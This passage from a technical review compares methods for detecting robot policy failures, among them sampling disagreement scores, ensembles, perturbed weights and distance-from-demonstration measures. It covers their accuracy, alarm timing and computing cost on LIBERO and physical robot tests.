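With AND, the band and the time-varying threshold have the same balanced accuracy, 78%. The time-varying threshold gives its alarms earlier, after 30% of the allowed time instead of 47%, and timestep-wise accuracy gives it credit for this. In the balanced form that Römer and colleagues report, it is

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ · [(1/P) · Σ (1 − t/T) + true negative rate]

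where P is the number of failed rollouts, T is the time limit, and the sum runs over the failed rollouts in which the monitor raised an alarm, at time t. The term 1 − t/T is the share of the allowed time during which the monitor's verdict was correct. The time-varying threshold reaches 0.65 and the band 0.62.

On this metric, a monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm, if it flags every rollout at the start, or if it classifies every rollout correctly but waits until the time limit. A useful monitor must therefore score above 0.5, and 0.65 is not far above that.

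Timestep-wise accuracy also counts time from the start of the rollout and ignores when the failure happened. An alarm at 30% of the allowed time scores 0.7 even if the robot knocked over the milk at 10%, while an alarm at 80% scores only 0.2 even if it came before an accident at 90%. Podolinsky and colleagues instead count a failure as detected early if the alarm comes no later than the moment the mistake becomes apparent. This requires labeling that moment in every failed rollout, so they had a Gemini model watch the videos and do it, which cost about one cent per failure.

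## How well the scores separate failed from successful rollouts

*SAFE* has the broadest test of sampling scores on large policies. It covers OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts for each of the ten tasks, and a reimplementation of π0 in SimplerEnv, with 100 rollouts for each of eight tasks. The researchers sampled ten actions at every decision. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its rollouts, π0-FAST in 60.2% and π0 in 85.2%.

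### Results for vision-language-action models

The researchers repeated the test with three random splits of the tasks. On LIBERO-10, each split had seven "seen" tasks, which they used to train and tune the detectors, and three "unseen" ones. Sampling scores need no training, but the seen tasks still determined settings such as the clustering threshold. The table gives the ROC-AUC on unseen tasks, where 50% is guessing:

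| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0 in SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 65.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Gripper variance | 64.5% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| Translation variance | 59.0% | 80.0% | 54.7% | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Cluster entropy | 51.4% | 80.5% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| STAC | – | 85.3% | 47.9% | 62.2% | 65.1% |
| Best token score | 53.8% | 69.4% | – | – | 61.6% |
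| Trained detector | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% |

The four token scores use the token probabilities from a single sample. The best of them is high when the policy picked at least one very improbable token. The other three averaged between 54% and 58%. These averages cover only OpenVLA and π0-FAST, because π0 doesn't output tokens. On the same two policies, total variance averaged 70.0%, so drawing ten samples was clearly more informative than using the token probabilities from one.

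An average of about 70% is well above guessing, but a threshold on such a score will either miss many failures or interrupt many rollouts that would have succeeded.

Total variance has a slightly higher average than cluster entropy, but only because cluster entropy is no better than guessing on OpenVLA. Cluster entropy reaches 80.5% on π0-FAST, and without OpenVLA it would average 75.4%, ahead of total variance at 72.5%.

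Both averages are also uncertain. In SimplerEnv, where each split had only one unseen task per robot, the standard deviation between splits was 16 percentage points for both scores. For STAC on π0 it was 21 points, partly because π0 failed in only about 74 of its 500 LIBERO-10 rollouts. Three unseen tasks therefore contain about 22 failures on average, so a few unusual ones can change the result considerably.

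The trained detector, a small network that learned from the hidden states of rollouts labelled as successes or failures, has the highest average. Its lead over total variance is larger on seen tasks, where it reached 81.4% and total variance reached 71.3%. Total variance lost only half a point on unseen tasks, as one would expect from a score that learns nothing from particular tasks. Some other detectors lost far more. One that uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how close the policy's hidden state is to stored successes and failures fell from 80.3% to 67.5%, below total variance. Sampling scores are therefore better suited to a robot that constantly receives new instructions than to one that repeats a few known tasks.

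### Why the results depend on the policy

The policies failed in different ways. *SAFE* found that in most of OpenVLA's failed rollouts, the robot froze in the middle of the task or shook around one position. A frozen policy may well propose the same tiny movement in all ten samples, which would keep the disagreement low. In most of π0-FAST's failures, unstable actions took the arm into strange positions and out of the camera's view. Sampling scores should catch this kind of failure, and STAC had the highest ROC-AUC of any method on π0-FAST's unseen tasks. This suggests that how well the scores work depends on the type of failure, but confirming it would require computing the scores separately for frozen and erratic rollouts.

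Freezing doesn't explain why total variance still reached 65.4% on OpenVLA while cluster entropy stayed near 50%, but the clustering threshold might. The researchers tried eight thresholds between 0.01 and 5 for π0-FAST, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for OpenVLA, where they chose 0.01. If a coordinate runs from −1 to 1, each of OpenVLA's 256 bins is about 0.008 wide, so two samples that differ by two bins are 0.016 apart, too far to merge at a threshold of 0.01. Ten samples would then form nearly ten groups in both successful and failed rollouts, and the entropy would hardly change. Variance would still distinguish slightly scattered samples from widely scattered ones. If this is right, a larger threshold would improve cluster entropy's result on OpenVLA, and the 51.4% is due more to the threshold than to the method.

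The gripper probably dominates total variance for every policy, not only π0, since the results for total and gripper variance differ by at most 1.4 points in all four columns. This does not hurt detection for π0 on LIBERO-10, where disagreement about translation is nearly useless. For π0-FAST, however, translation alone reaches 80.0% and rotation alone 77.3%, both higher than total variance. The gripper's large numerical range appears to obscure the better signal. Rescaling the coordinates before summing them might avoid this, although no fixed set of weights would suit both policies.

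### The physical robot test

*SAFE* also tested failure detectors on a physical Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST. The 13 tasks included closing a drawer, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth. For each task, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts, 780 in all. They set aside three tasks as unseen in each of five splits.

The best detector on unseen tasks was again a trained one, which reached 64.2%, compared with 86.8% on seen tasks. The researchers suggest that the physical tasks were more diverse than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common with each other.

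The test on the physical robot excluded scores that need several action samples, because the researchers considered repeated sampling too slow for controlling a real robot. The results of about 70% for total variance and cluster entropy come only from simulation. The most similar score tested on the physical robot was a version of STAC that compares one action chunk with the next. It averaged 73.7% on unseen tasks in simulation but only 38.0% on the physical robot.

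A result below 50% means that successful rollouts tended to have higher scores than failed ones. This may be partly because each physical rollout ran for a fixed time, even after the robot had succeeded. A robot with nothing left to do may keep changing its plan, while one that has frozen repeats the same plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because SimplerEnv rollouts also ran for a fixed time and the score reached 70.4% there.

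### Action-chunk entropy and STAC on single-task policies

Römer and colleagues tested their detector, FIPER, on smaller policies that each perform one task. Three tasks were simulated: pushing two blocks into boxes of matching colors (400 test rollouts), putting a block on a target area (800) and PushT (300). The other two used physical robots, one folding a rope into a pretzel shape and the other pushing a chair under a table, with 20 test rollouts each. To provoke failures, they changed details such as block size or the rope's starting position.

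The table shows the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes left unflagged. FIPER raises an alarm only if action-chunk entropy (ACE) and the novelty of the camera images are both high.

| Task | ACE | STAC | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 76% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 75% / 57% |
| Stacking blocks | 84% / 61% | 35% / 96% | 84% / 62% |
| PushT | 99% / 43% | 49% / 93% | 98% / 44% |
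| Folding a rope | 100% / 64% | 69% / 64% | 100% / 70% |
| Pushing a chair | 100% / 60% | 100% / 75% | 100% / 93% |
| Average | 92% / 56% | 52% / 83% | 92% / 65% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74% | 68% | 78% |

In PushT, ACE and STAC both have a balanced accuracy of 71%, but ACE catches nearly every failure and interrupts more than half of the successes, while STAC misses half of the failures and interrupts few successes. Much of this difference may come from the thresholds. Römer and colleagues used a sensitive time-varying threshold for ACE and a stricter constant one for STAC, because each worked best overall for that score. Comparing their ROC-AUCs would show which score separates the rollouts better, independent of the choice of threshold.

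False alarms matter most where the policy usually succeeds. Based on the success rates that Römer and colleagues report, the 400 sorting rollouts contained about 260 successes and 140 failures. ACE would have raised about 106 correct alarms and 120 false ones, so more than half of its alarms would have been false.

FIPER's average balanced accuracy is 78%, compared with 74% for ACE, but four fifths of that difference comes from the 20 rollouts of the chair task, where FIPER scores 96% and ACE scores 80%. The two differ by at most 1 point on each simulated task, and checking the novelty of the images added almost nothing in those 1,500 rollouts. It may be more useful on physical robots, but the test had too few rollouts to establish this. For example, the rope task had ten successes and ten failures, so at a given threshold one extra false alarm would lower its balanced accuracy by 5 points.

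ACE could give a different result on a new set of 20 rollouts, even though its reported standard deviation is zero. The five repetitions used different random seeds, which affect the training of the novelty network. ACE has no network to train, so its results stay the same across repetitions.

Römer and colleagues compared the average scores of four groups: successes and failures under familiar conditions, and successes and failures under changed conditions. A good failure score should be higher for a failure under familiar conditions than for a success under changed ones. ACE showed a clear gap between these two groups, larger than the gap for STAC. The gaps were generally smaller for scores computed from actions than for those computed from observations, and the researchers conclude that failures are harder to detect from a policy's outputs than from its inputs. Even so, ACE had a higher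 balanced accuracy than any of the observation scores tested. A few extreme values can widen the gap between averages without helping a threshold classify the remaining rollouts.

The FIPER paper acknowledges that the method's 78% may be too low for uses such as an assembly line, where a monitor has to catch failures reliably and every false alarm is expensive.

### Scores from actions and scores from observations

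An earlier paper, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), favored observation scores. It compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, including putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. It tested each task under familiar conditions and with a camera that moved up by 10 cm during the rollout, as if bumped. Of the nine scores, only STAC used repeated samples, with 256 per decision.

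Their own score, logpZO, measures how unfamiliar an observation is. They train a flow-matching network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into Gaussian noise. The network's output for a familiar observation should then resemble typical Gaussian noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to produce unusually large values. The score is the squared length of this output. It requires neither failed rollouts nor extra action samples.

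Xu and colleagues ranked the scores on two accuracy measures for each of the eight combinations of task and condition, giving 16 rankings. STAC placed in the top three nine times and first four times. The novelty score placed in the top three 11 times and first at least nine times. STAC outperformed the novelty score in some settings but ranked high less consistently.

The second of the two measures, weighted accuracy, needs some care. Xu and colleagues describe it as reflecting the true mix of successes and failures, but their formula is

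weighted accuracy = β · TPR + (1 − β) · TNR

where β is the share of rollouts that succeeded, TPR is the share of failures caught and TNR is the share of successes left unflagged. With a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, catching failures makes up 90% of the measure, although failures are only 10% of the rollouts. Matching the true mix would require the opposite weights. Half of the 16 rankings therefore favor sensitive scores whenever the policy usually succeeds. On the nut task under familiar conditions, STAC's weighted accuracy was 38%. With a success rate of about 90%, this means that it caught only 31% to 42% of the failures, whatever its rate of false alarms.

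The comparison also used STAC with a running total and a constant threshold, as in the original Sentinel experiments. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying conformal band, its weighted accuracy rose from 38% to 76% on the nut task and fell from 72% to 46% on the hammer task with the bumped camera. Its average over the eight settings stayed at 43%. Because the results on individual tasks depend so much on the threshold, they are weak evidence about the underlying score.

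Römer and colleagues later found a somewhat different ranking, with logpZO averaging 69% balanced accuracy, about the same as STAC's 68% and below ACE's 74%. In *SAFE*, a version of logpZO that used hidden states and also learned from failures reached 79.7% on seen tasks, compared with 71.3% for total variance. On unseen tasks, both scored about 71%. The three studies suggest that checking for unfamiliar inputs works better than measuring disagreement when tasks are close to known ones, but not when they are new, and neither approach is reliable enough to replace the other.

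### Comparisons from 2026

In their May 2026 comparison, which also covered π0.5, Park and colleagues found similar balanced accuracies for all four sampling scores. STAC averaged 60%, and cluster entropy, ACE and EigenScore averaged 59% to 63%. A trained detector from *SAFE* averaged 78%, and Park and colleagues' own averaged 84%. These figures are for decisions at fixed thresholds, so they are compatible with the ROC-AUCs of about 70% in *SAFE*.

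Two of the weak results in *SAFE* reappeared. Cluster entropy again did poorly on OpenVLA, and STAC was again no better than guessing for π0 on unseen tasks, at 49%. The second result is especially informative because scores in *SAFE* varied so much between splits that the original finding could have been due to chance.

Park and colleagues conclude that disagreement among samples doesn't reliably reflect task failure when the detector has no examples of failure. But their comparison can't separate the effect of those examples from the effect of the input, because the trained detectors had both failed rollouts to learn from and hidden states as input, while the sampling scores had no examples of failure and used only the sampled actions. This was true even of EigenScore, which was originally computed from hidden states. Five other detectors, which measured how unfamiliar the hidden states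 were, also received examples of failure. The best of them, a version of logpZO, averaged 66%, only slightly above EigenScore, so how a detector learned from labelled failures and hidden states evidently mattered too.

The results for sampling were more favorable in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026). Disagreement among sampled actions had an average ROC-AUC of 81.4% and a balanced accuracy of 71.2% on the 12 task sets of LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changed conditions. The study's own method, which compares the outputs of slightly altered copies of the policy, reached 86.6% and 76.0% and had the higher ROC-AUC on every task set.

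The 81.4% is about 11 points higher than the result for total variance in *SAFE*, but the two are comparable only if both tests kept rollout length from revealing the outcome. The 81.4% is also an average, and sampling failed completely on one task set, Object-Pos, whose name suggests that objects were in new positions. Sampling scored 48.4% there, while the altered copies scored 64.0%.

Which sampling score works best also depends on the policy. On a physical task with blocks, Seligmann and colleagues found that ACE had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than STAC with the policy X-VLA (0.82 against 0.35), but a smaller one with π0.5 (0.60 against 0.84). An engineer with a new policy would therefore have to test several scores on it, including on failed rollouts, before choosing one. This weakens the main practical argument for sampling scores, that they can work without examples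 of failure.

### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

Detection time as a fraction of the rollout doesn't show whether an alarm came before the failure, so researchers also need to know when each failure happened.

For *SAFE*, people watched videos of the failed rollouts and marked the moment they would have taken control. This was easy when the robot broke something. When it froze or kept missing an object, the annotators waited a few seconds or attempts before marking, since the robot might have recovered. When a robot was making good progress but ran out of time, they marked the end of the rollout. Many marks are therefore later than the first sign of trouble, so an alarm can come before the mark even though something has already gone wrong.

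*SAFE* compares alarms with these marks rollout by rollout for only one detector, a trained one. With a false-alarm target of 15%, the detector raised some alarms before the marked failure for both π0 and π0-FAST. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, it flagged 40% of the failures after only one timestep. The robot had barely moved, so the detector was probably responding to the task or the starting scene, perhaps because it had learned which situations are difficult for the policy. Such a warning is useful, but it doesn't show that the detector can detect a plan going wrong.

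For the sampling scores, *SAFE* gives only average alarm times, plotted next to the average marked time of failure. These averages can hide alarms that came after the failure. Suppose one robot fails at 30% of the allowed time and another at 90%, and the monitor raises an alarm at 50% in both rollouts. The average alarm, at 50%, comes before the average failure, at 60%, but the first robot had already failed. Missed failures instead make the average alarm later, because *SAFE* counts them as alarms at the very end.

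Park and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, mark the start of each failure from video and plotted the average. Their trained detector tended to raise alarms near the marked start. The four sampling scores averaged between 52% and 54% on time-weighted accuracy, barely above the 50% of a monitor that never raises an alarm. When these scores did catch failures, the alarms came too late, or with too many false alarms, to raise this accuracy much.

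ACE looks faster than STAC in the tests by Römer and colleagues. In the failures each method caught, ACE raised its alarm after an average of 25% of the allowed time and STAC after 42%. In the rope task, ACE's average was 13%, or about the ninth of 70 decisions. In two of the ten failures in that task, the rope sprang back after the robot laid it down because the researchers had twisted it about its own axis. This problem becomes visible only after the robot has placed one end of the rope, and an alarm at the ninth decision might well come before then.

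But ACE also raised an alarm in 36% of the successful rope rollouts and 57% of the successful PushT rollouts. Before anything goes wrong, a rollout that will fail may look much like one that will succeed. If so, ACE would raise early alarms in many failed rollouts for the same reasons it raises false alarms in successful ones. A convincing test of prediction would compare how often ACE raises alarms before the marked failure with how often it does so in successful rollouts over the same period, and count only the excess as evidence that it predicts failures.

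STAC's alarms in the tests by Xu and colleagues were clearly too late. The table gives average times in timesteps under familiar conditions:

| Task | Time to complete the task | STAC alarm, constant threshold | STAC alarm, time-varying band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Passing a hammer | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Assembling a frame | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Moving a can | 116 | 384 | 306 |

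With the constant threshold, the average alarm came long after a successful robot would have finished, though part of the delay reflects misses if missed failures were counted as alarms at the time limit. A simple timer could have done as well. On the nut task, the completion time had a standard deviation of 20 timesteps. A timer set to 211 timesteps, three standard deviations above the average, would have gone off 141 timesteps before STAC's average alarm.

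The time-varying band moved the average alarm to before the usual completion time in three of the four tasks. Alarms this early could come before the failure, but we can't tell how often they did because the failure times weren't marked.

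## Failures in which the samples agree

A policy can produce the same wrong movement in all K samples, and a score based on disagreement then gives no warning. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the same network. Several methods from 2026 therefore compare different networks, or measure how far a situation lies from the demonstrations.

### What repeated samples leave out

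Lee and Har, in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, split the variance of the actions into two parts:

variance of the actions = average variance within a network + variance of the mean action between networks

The formula covers all the networks that are plausible given the training data. Its first part is the aleatoric uncertainty and its second is the epistemic uncertainty. Repeated sampling measures only the aleatoric part, and only for the one network that training produced.

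Suppose two policies have learned from the same demonstrations, none of which showed a glass jug. The table gives the sideways position of the hand as it passes the milk carton or reaches for the jug's handle:

| Situation | Samples of policy 1 | Samples of policy 2 | Variance within each policy | Variance between the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk carton | half at −10 cm, half at +10 cm | the same | 100 cm² | 0 |
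| Jug | all at 0 cm | all at +8 cm | 0 | 16 cm² |

Sampling actions from either policy gives a high disagreement score at the carton, where both policies are working properly, and a score of zero at the jug, where at least one of them is reaching for the wrong place. Comparing the two policies with each other ranks the situations correctly, with a higher score at the jug than at the carton.

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) shows that samples from one policy can still spread when the network has to extrapolate beyond its training data, much as they do when several actions are valid. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) partly avoids this ambiguity by scoring only the action chunk that the policy is generating. Once that chunk is heading to the left of the carton, other samples that would have gone right don't affect the score.

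### Confident mistakes

In one of Lee and Har's simulated rollouts, π0.5 picks up a bowl correctly and then puts it where the plate stood in the demonstrations, although the plate has moved. *CalVLA* (2026) describes robots that continue with confident actions after missing a grasp, and explains that imitation doesn't teach a policy whether its actions will succeed. Seligmann and colleagues saw policies repeat an action endlessly or fall back on "default" actions unrelated to the scene. They expect their detector to miss a policy that confidently stops, as OpenVLA may do when it freezes.

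A policy can also carry out the wrong task smoothly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction but kept the scene the same. They found that the instruction contributed only weakly to the actions, and that success doesn't show that a policy follows the instruction, since it may infer the task from the scene. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials of a chained-task test because of language errors. It chose the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time in 12 trials, and got the target wrong in the other eight. Reaching for the wrong cup is still a well-practised movement, so there is little reason to expect the samples to disagree.

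Samples do not always agree in failures of this kind. The misplaced bowl comes from a set of tasks on which the variance of repeated samples had a ROC-AUC of 94.3%, so the samples must have scattered at some point in most of that set's failures. Object-Pos, the set with moved objects on which detection by sampling failed completely, is a better example. π0.5 succeeded in only 21% of these rollouts, and action-chunk entropy (ACE) had a ROC-AUC of 42.8%, which means that failed rollouts tended to have slightly lower entropy than successful ones.

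Choosing the best of the K samples doesn't solve the problem either. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that when a policy can't do a task, all K samples lead to bad outcomes, so its selection program can also return "none of the above". Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge video of the robot because STAC caught only 44% of the failures in which the plan stayed steady.

### Comparing two trained policies

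Comparing networks is an older idea than VLAs. In an ensemble, several networks are trained independently on the same task. They should behave alike where demonstrations are plentiful, but may differ elsewhere. EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 imitation learning method, used the variance between the networks' outputs to decide when a human expert should take over.

Training several VLAs from scratch would be very expensive. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, instead start from one pretrained policy and fine-tune it twice, with the data in a different random order. (Two of them also developed FIPER.) Their score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), uses the small steps by which a flow policy turns noise into a chunk:

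1. The first policy starts from random noise and takes its steps from τ = 0 to τ = 1.
2. At selected steps, the second policy computes the direction in which it would continue from the same half-finished chunk.
3. The program squares the distance between the two directions and multiplies it by τ / (1 − τ).
4. It averages the results over the steps and over several starting chunks.

The weight is 1 at τ = 0.5, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9, so disagreement about a nearly finished chunk counts most. Römer and colleagues prove that, for ideal flows, the weighted total equals the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions.

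At the milk carton, a half-finished chunk that leans left leads both policies to the left, and the score stays low. The score rises if one policy splits its samples between the two routes and the other sends them all into the carton, although both means are 0 cm. A simpler score, the distance between independently drawn samples of the two policies, would be high at the carton whenever one sample went left and the other right, even if the two policies agree.

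Römer and colleagues tested VFD mainly with SmolVLA, a VLA with 550 million parameters. On a physical arm, it had to place a bowl on a plate, stack bowls and put a Lego brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background (152 rollouts). They also used 1,800 rollouts of LIBERO-Plus, a simulation with changed cameras, lighting and layouts, and 200 PushT rollouts of a small policy under familiar conditions. All thresholds came from successful rollouts. The table gives the share of failures flagged, followed by the share of successes left unflagged:

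| Test | VFD | ACE | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 60% / 87% | 22% / 85% | 4% / 83% |
| LIBERO-Plus, all changes | 92% / 66% | 75% / 75% | 65% / 75% |
| LIBERO-Plus, moved camera only | 90% / 54% | 73% / 74% | 72% / 63% |
| PushT | 38% / 89% | 23% / 86% | 13% / 97% |

On the physical robot, the gain was large. STAC flagged 17% of the successes but only 4% of the failures, so by its measure the policy was, if anything, steadier when it failed. On LIBERO-Plus, VFD caught more failures than ACE but also raised more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy was 79%, compared with 75% for ACE. With a moved camera, VFD did no better than ACE (72% compared with 73%).

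The comparison may be a little unfair to ACE. FIPER sets the bin width from past successful rollouts, whereas Römer and colleagues set it to 3% of the range of the samples. If that range is computed from only the samples at the current decision, doubling the distances between them leaves the entropy unchanged, so the score doesn't measure how large the scatter is. They report that this version worked better than fixed bins in their experiments, but a poor result for it is weak evidence about other measures of spread.

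The two policies also agreed in many failures. VFD missed 40% of the failures on the physical robot, 70% of those in the drawer task and 62% of those in PushT. Both policies start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same demonstrations, so both can learn to put the bowl where the plate used to be. Using four policies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the physical robot from 73% to 78%. A check for unfamiliar observations, logpZO, reached 70% but raised far more false alarms than the two-policy ensemble.

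These tests also don't cover misunderstood instructions. LIBERO-Plus includes reworded instructions, but the researchers excluded those rollouts because SmolVLA succeeded in too few of them (6%).

A separate test measured how well the scores predict, from the first image alone, which tasks a policy will fail. For SmolVLA, the rank correlation between score and failure was 0.71 for VFD and 0.31 for ACE. For FastWAM, a policy that also learned to predict video, it was 0.44 for VFD and −0.29 for ACE. The negative correlation means that FastWAM's samples tended to scatter more on tasks where it failed less, as one would expect if those tasks allowed several good plans.

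### Adding noise to the weights

Lee and Har replace the second policy with altered copies of the first. If training has firmly determined what to do in a situation, a small change to the weights should hardly affect the actions. Where it hasn't, the same change may affect them a lot. To a weight matrix with d columns, they add

ΔW = (σ / √d) · A · Bᵀ

A and B are matrices of random numbers with 64 columns each, and σ sets the strength of the noise. For a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix, A and B together hold about 262,000 numbers, a sixteenth of what independent noise for every weight would need.

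The program draws each copy's noise once per rollout, so the copy behaves consistently over time. At each decision, the original policy and four copies each produce a chunk from the same starting noise, and the score is the variance of the five chunks. The robot executes only the original's chunk. In π0.5, the copies' noise goes into the vision-language part, where it affects how the policy interprets the scene.

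Sharing the starting noise mostly keeps harmless variety out of the score, but it can fail when the noise is near the boundary between two routes. Suppose the original policy passes a carton on the left when the starting number is negative and on the right when it is positive, while a copy switches sides at 0.1 instead of 0. With a starting number of 0.05, the original goes right and the copy goes left, although both routes are good.

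The tests used 6,000 rollouts of π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, in 12 sets of tasks. Lee and Har computed the variance of five ordinary samples with the same formula, so that comparison isolates the effect of changing the weights instead of the starting noise. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for each kind of change, with Object-Pos, one of the four sets with moved objects, also shown separately:

| What changed | Altered copies | Variance of samples | ACE |
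|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of objects | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| Object-Pos alone | 64% | 48% | 43% |
| Surroundings | 84% | 79% | 87% |
| Appearance of objects | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| All 12 sets | 87% | 81% | 84% |

Altered copies beat the variance of samples on every set, but they beat ACE on six sets and lost to it on six, including all three versions of the long LIBERO-10 tasks. Without Object-Pos, their average lead over ACE shrinks from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. ACE had only five samples per decision here, compared with 32 or more in the FIPER experiments, and it ignores the gripper and the hand's rotation. How a score measures disagreement can evidently matter as much as whether the weights vary. Nobody seems to have computed ACE from altered copies.

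With thresholds set from successful rollouts, ordinary samples had a lower average balanced accuracy than altered copies, but did better on four of the 12 sets. ACE averaged 71%, about the same as ordinary samples.

Increasing the number of outputs from two to five raised the average ROC-AUC only slightly, from 85.2% to 86.6% for altered copies and from 80.6% to 81.4% for ordinary samples. A single altered copy was therefore more informative than four extra ordinary samples, which fits the argument that repeated samples miss some information.

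In a physical test, π0.5 had to put a cup in a box. The policy had trained on a green cup, and the 50 test rollouts used a black one. The ROC-AUC was 86% for altered copies, 80% for the variance of samples and 72% for ACE. Random network distillation, which checks for unfamiliar internal states, scored highest, at 95%. The test had only one task and one obvious change, so unfamiliarity may have been nearly equivalent to risk of failure.

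The noise must be the right strength, and choosing that strength requires examples of failure. Lee and Har used σ = 0.6 in simulation and σ = 0.1 on the robot, where they chose the value using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts. At σ = 0.3, the ROC-AUC on those rollouts fell to 40%. The method needs no training, but its users must either collect failures or rely on a value found elsewhere.

Altered copies of a policy also work when the policy has no randomness, as with OpenVLA-OFT. With one altered copy of OpenVLA-OFT, Lee and Har reached a ROC-AUC of 95.8% on LIBERO-10. This was the best result among the alteration strengths they tried on those rollouts.

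Römer and colleagues also tried replacing their second policy with noise. On the physical robot, this gave a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 70% for two trained policies with the same number of calculations and 54% for ACE. Noise in the action expert alone gave at most 62%. Much of what SmolVLA hasn't learned therefore seems to be how to interpret images and instructions, and repeatedly sampling the action expert doesn't change that interpretation.

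### Measuring the distance from the demonstrations

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) store the hidden states that a finished policy computes for its training demonstrations, and fit a Gaussian process to them. Their method needs no second policy or altered copies. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of the smooth functions that could pass through a set of known points. Its variance is small near those points and grows with distance, because functions that agree at the points can differ elsewhere.

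With a single stored state, the score at distance d is

score = 1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²) / (1 + λ)

where ℓ sets how quickly familiarity fades and λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the stored state itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The full version handles more than a thousand stored states at once. One variant reads the vision-language part of SmolVLA and another the action expert.

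On the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, the rank correlation between a task's score and its failure rate was 0.77 for the vision-language variant, 0.75 for VFD and 0.43 for ACE. But counting the demonstrations of each task gave 0.82. The policies had at first seen demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks and failed nearly every attempt at the others. A score could therefore correlate strongly with failure rate by being higher for the tasks missing from the training data.

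Within a task, the advantage nearly disappeared. After further training, ROC-AUCs for predicting failure from the first image were 61% and 57% for the two variants and 55% for VFD, while ACE was near or below chance. Luck limits any such prediction, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same starting situation. When Keller and colleagues disturbed the inputs, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction, the two variants and VFD reached 75% to 79%, but they did not include ACE in that test.

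Keller and colleagues also found that ACE can be an indirect sign of missing knowledge. Before the policies had any demonstrations of the seven missing tasks, their samples varied more on those tasks, and the rank correlation between ACE and the lack of demonstrations was 0.64. Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, while VFD's was still 0.82. Sampling one policy may therefore help detect tasks that are entirely new to it, but it is much less reliable for detecting smaller gaps in what the policy has learned.

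Scores based on distance from the demonstrations can also miss failures. A policy may repeatedly miss the same grasp in a familiar scene, which gets a low score whether or not the policy has learned to handle it. Conversely, mild image noise raised one version of the score without making the policy fail more often. Keller and colleagues did not test the scores as alarms during a rollout, so the scores' false-alarm rate in use is unknown.

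The three methods place different demands on the engineer:

| Method | Preparation | Extra memory | Extra work per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies (VFD) | fine-tune a second policy, about 4 GPU-hours for SmolVLA | a second full set of weights | 19% to 53% more computing time |
| Altered copies | choose the noise strength, using failed rollouts | two small matrices per altered weight matrix and copy | four more runs of the policy |
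| Distance from demonstrations | run the policy once over stored observations | hidden states, and a matrix that grows with the square of their number | a short calculation, or nine extra steps of the action expert |

The first row covers two versions of VFD. One compares the policies at only a single step of a single chunk. It takes less compute than the full version, but its balanced accuracy on the physical robot was 3 percentage points lower. Keller and colleagues scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 GPU-minutes with their vision-language variant and in 38.8 with the full version of VFD. The difference would be smaller with the single-step version.

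## What the extra samples cost, and what one sample can do

Repeated sampling needs no second policy or stored demonstrations, but it takes extra computing time at every decision. The amount depends on how much of the policy must rerun for each sample.

### Where the computing time goes

Because all K samples start from the same images and instruction, a program using π0 can run the vision-language backbone once and reuse its output, so only the smaller action expert runs for every sample. The program can also process the samples as a batch, which saves time because the graphics processor (GPU) loads the network's weights once per batch instead of once per sample. But once the GPU has no spare capacity, every further sample makes the batch slower.

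Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, measured the time that π0 needs for one decision on an NVIDIA A40 GPU:

| Samples | Time per decision | Relative to one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 ms | 1.0 |
| 5 | 174 ms | 1.4 |
| 10 | 231 ms | 1.9 |
| 20 | 360 ms | 3.0 |

Encoding the images and the instruction accounts for about 67 ms of each total, which leaves 54 ms for generating a single chunk. Each further sample in a batch adds only about 13 ms. Ten complete runs of the policy would take 1.2 seconds. Reusing the encoding cuts this to about 0.6 seconds, and also batching the samples cuts it to 0.23 seconds. Lyu and colleagues compute two scores from the samples in less than 1 ms total.

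The time rises almost linearly with the number of samples, even between one and five, so the A40 seems to have little spare capacity even when drawing one sample. If this trend continued, 32 samples would take about half a second and 256 samples more than three seconds.

The slowdown depends on the policy and the GPU. On an RTX 3090, *SAFE* found that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. π0-FAST probably slows down more because it generates a chunk token by token with its large language model, so each sample needs the large network and not just a small action expert.

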